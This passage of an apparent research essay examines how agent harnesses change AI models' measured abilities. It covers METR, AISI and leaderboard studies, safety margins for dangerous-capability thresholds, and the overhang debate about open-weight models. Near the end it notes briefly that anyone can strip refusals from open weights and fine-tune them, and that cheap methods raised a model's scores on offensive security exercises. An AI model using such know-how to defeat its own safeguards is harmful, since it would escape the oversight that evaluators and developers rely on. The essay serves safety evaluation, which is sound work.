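METR (2024) compared a year of its own harness work with the training that OpenAI gave GPT-4 after its main training run. On 195 tasks, including coding, web questions and numerical estimates, OpenAI's training raised the score in a basic harness from 5% to 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a rating model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step, which raised the score to 38%. This gain was not statistically significant, as each score had an uncertainty of about 6 points. It also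 did not come strictly from the harness, because the rating model was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.

METR concluded that it may be hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it well for agent work. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had tried only a few techniques and lacked full access to the weights. Two public harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

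Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found larger effects in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to a specialised one cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy to about a hundredth. They estimate that this equals roughly two years of falling prices for running models. After controlling for cost and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

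In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model explained nine times as much variance as the harness. This is compatible with the result from Gundlach and colleagues, who mostly measured how far specialised harnesses beat one general harness, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three coding harnesses on coding tasks. Gundlach and colleagues stress that a different baseline would have changed their results, and that they can't tell from their data whether harnesses improved over time or how much room for improvement is left.

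Davidson and colleagues also expected larger models to gain more. The evidence is mixed, since the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models gained the most from OpenCode on ProgramBench but little on SWE-bench Pro.

### Testing in several harnesses

To find a model's maximum ability, an evaluator should run it in several harnesses and take the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues advise. An average includes harnesses that fit the model badly. In *Pairing Matters*, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of 100 tasks in OpenHands but averaged 43.5 over the six harnesses, and anyone who downloads the model can choose OpenHands.

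Evaluators who compare several harnesses should rerun the one that scores highest, because the best of several scores is partly luck. That score tends to overstate the model's capability, though for a safety decision this at least errs on the side of caution.

METR's preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR compared these pairings with Claude Code and Codex (*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, 2026). When Claude Code or Codex fell far behind on a task, METR read the logs to check for a faulty connection. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored them.

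AISI has a checklist for the same kind of work. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, fix major failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, try the prompting techniques that might help, and record what didn't work. AISI thinks such experiments may help with forecasting, since what researchers can get a model to do today with a lot of effort may indicate what later models will do easily.

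### Leaving a safety margin

Even careful testing can't include harnesses that nobody has written yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating a measured dangerous ability as a lower bound and starting protective measures below the level that would cause concern. To do this, an evaluator can lower the success rate that counts as passing a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass.

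Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the model reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, someone who can make 22 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. A later harness that makes many attempts and selects well among them could therefore make the model succeed more reliably.

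A margin can also be a judgment about future versions. In its report on the closed model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also cited its earlier finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain severe risks. Further development can include more training, so such a judgment covers more than a new harness.

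A fixed margin in points doesn't suit every release score. SE-Agent multiplied DeepSeek-V3-0324's odds of success by about 2.6. If a later harness did the same for another model, a release score of 10% would become about 23%, 50% would become 72%, and 90% would become 96%. Whether gains on dangerous tasks follow this pattern is unknown, and SE-Agent's baseline was weak for its time. A model would need a much larger margin if its release score came from a badly matched harness, as gpt-oss-120b's leaderboard score probably did.

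Davidson and colleagues note that a developer can use a smaller margin if it monitors use through its API and blocks risky enhancements. A developer of open weights can't do this, so more depends on the margin it chooses before release. Rules that apply only to large training runs don't cover harness improvements, which need very little computation by comparison.

### What evaluators and developers of open models do

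Most of the companies behind the leading open-weight models have made no public commitment to test models in a way that does not underestimate their full abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, and seven of these policies include an intention to test this way. Meta's is one of the seven, but NVIDIA's is not. DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) were not among the twelve in December 2025, though they may still test this way without a published policy.

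In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek tested the effect of the harness by running the same weights in several harnesses, with the same settings and a limit of 500 steps. It made eight attempts per task on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and three on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It concluded that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses, and credited the variety of tools and formats in the training data. Liu and Han's results are mostly consistent with this, except that OpenCode led on the hard tasks. DeepSeek was checking that the model hadn't become dependent on one harness, so the test doesn't estimate how much a better harness might add later.

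In AISI's mid-2026 tests of cybersecurity skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not tune anything to them. If so, the true lag is somewhat shorter. Better harnesses could shorten it further after release, unless the closed models gain as much.

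Nobody seems to have published regular reruns of old open models in new harnesses. AISI could do such reruns, because it keeps a fixed subset of 70 of its 96 tasks to compare models over time. METR expects to keep comparing its harnesses with commercial ones, but on new models as they come out. Its Time Horizon 1.1 data include no Chinese model, according to a 2026 forum post by louismegatron. METR last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, with the older method, according to a comment in another forum discussion, *How far behind are open models*.

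In a rare case of retesting, the maintainers of a games leaderboard reran 8 of its 23 models after updating the harness, for a total of 34,725 episodes (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026). Their other episodes cost about $8 to $13 each on average, so the reruns would have cost roughly $270,000 to $450,000. Most benchmarks are cheaper, but such costs help explain why maintainers prefer to keep old scores.

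### A loose lower bound, or close to the limit?

Some researchers and forum writers believe that current models have large unused abilities, often called an overhang. On this view, a release score is a loose lower bound on a model's capability, because an evaluator has a few weeks with the model while thousands of users may have years. Small changes to an agent can matter on unfamiliar tasks. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction in a general agent so that it would report difficulties and hand back control, after which the harness told it to continue. The average score rose on the ARC-AGI-3 games and on a maze benchmark, but barely changed on Terminal-Bench. A harness written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent.

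Progress in other models may also help an old one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a closed model, gained 17 points from harnesses it wrote itself and 31 from harnesses written by stronger models. The techniques most closely associated with high scores built the structure of the task into the harness, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model's understanding of the task, now written into the code. The source of the gain matters little for safety, since the old model can do the task either way. But using a stronger model to propose harnesses doesn't always help, as TRIAGE's searches on Go tasks showed.

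Raising a model's score after release can also be inexpensive. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), less than $36 of computation raised an open model's score on a set of security exercises by more than 40%, although some of the methods went beyond the harness and changed the model's weights.

The opposing view is that a score from a competent harness is already close to the limit. METR's year of work on GPT-4 and Qwen Code's flat record support this view. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* doubts that makers of commercial harnesses could raise SWE-bench scores by more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, even if they tried. The commenter also notes that model developers advertise SWE-bench scores, while Claude Code and Cursor don't.

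Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a competent harness. Mavrin's results for gpt-oss-20b suggest that OpenAI's own figure was near the limit for a single attempt, but a score from a mismatched harness would probably have been far below it. The two sides also tend to have different tasks in mind. The evidence for a limit comes mostly from short repairs and general agent tasks with well-known routines, while the larger gains come from games, program reconstruction and methods that use far more computation per task.

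Neither kind of evidence is very informative about dangerous abilities, which developers may not have trained for and public harnesses rarely target. METR warned in 2024 that tasks involving such abilities might leave more room for easy improvement than its own test set did.

An evaluator can get closer to an upper limit on a model's later capability by testing it under better conditions than later users will have, such as using a version that does not refuse requests or having permission to fine-tune it. The developer of a closed model can keep those advantages from the public. Once the weights are open, anyone can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model, so an evaluator's only lasting advantage would be more skill or computation than later users are likely to apply.
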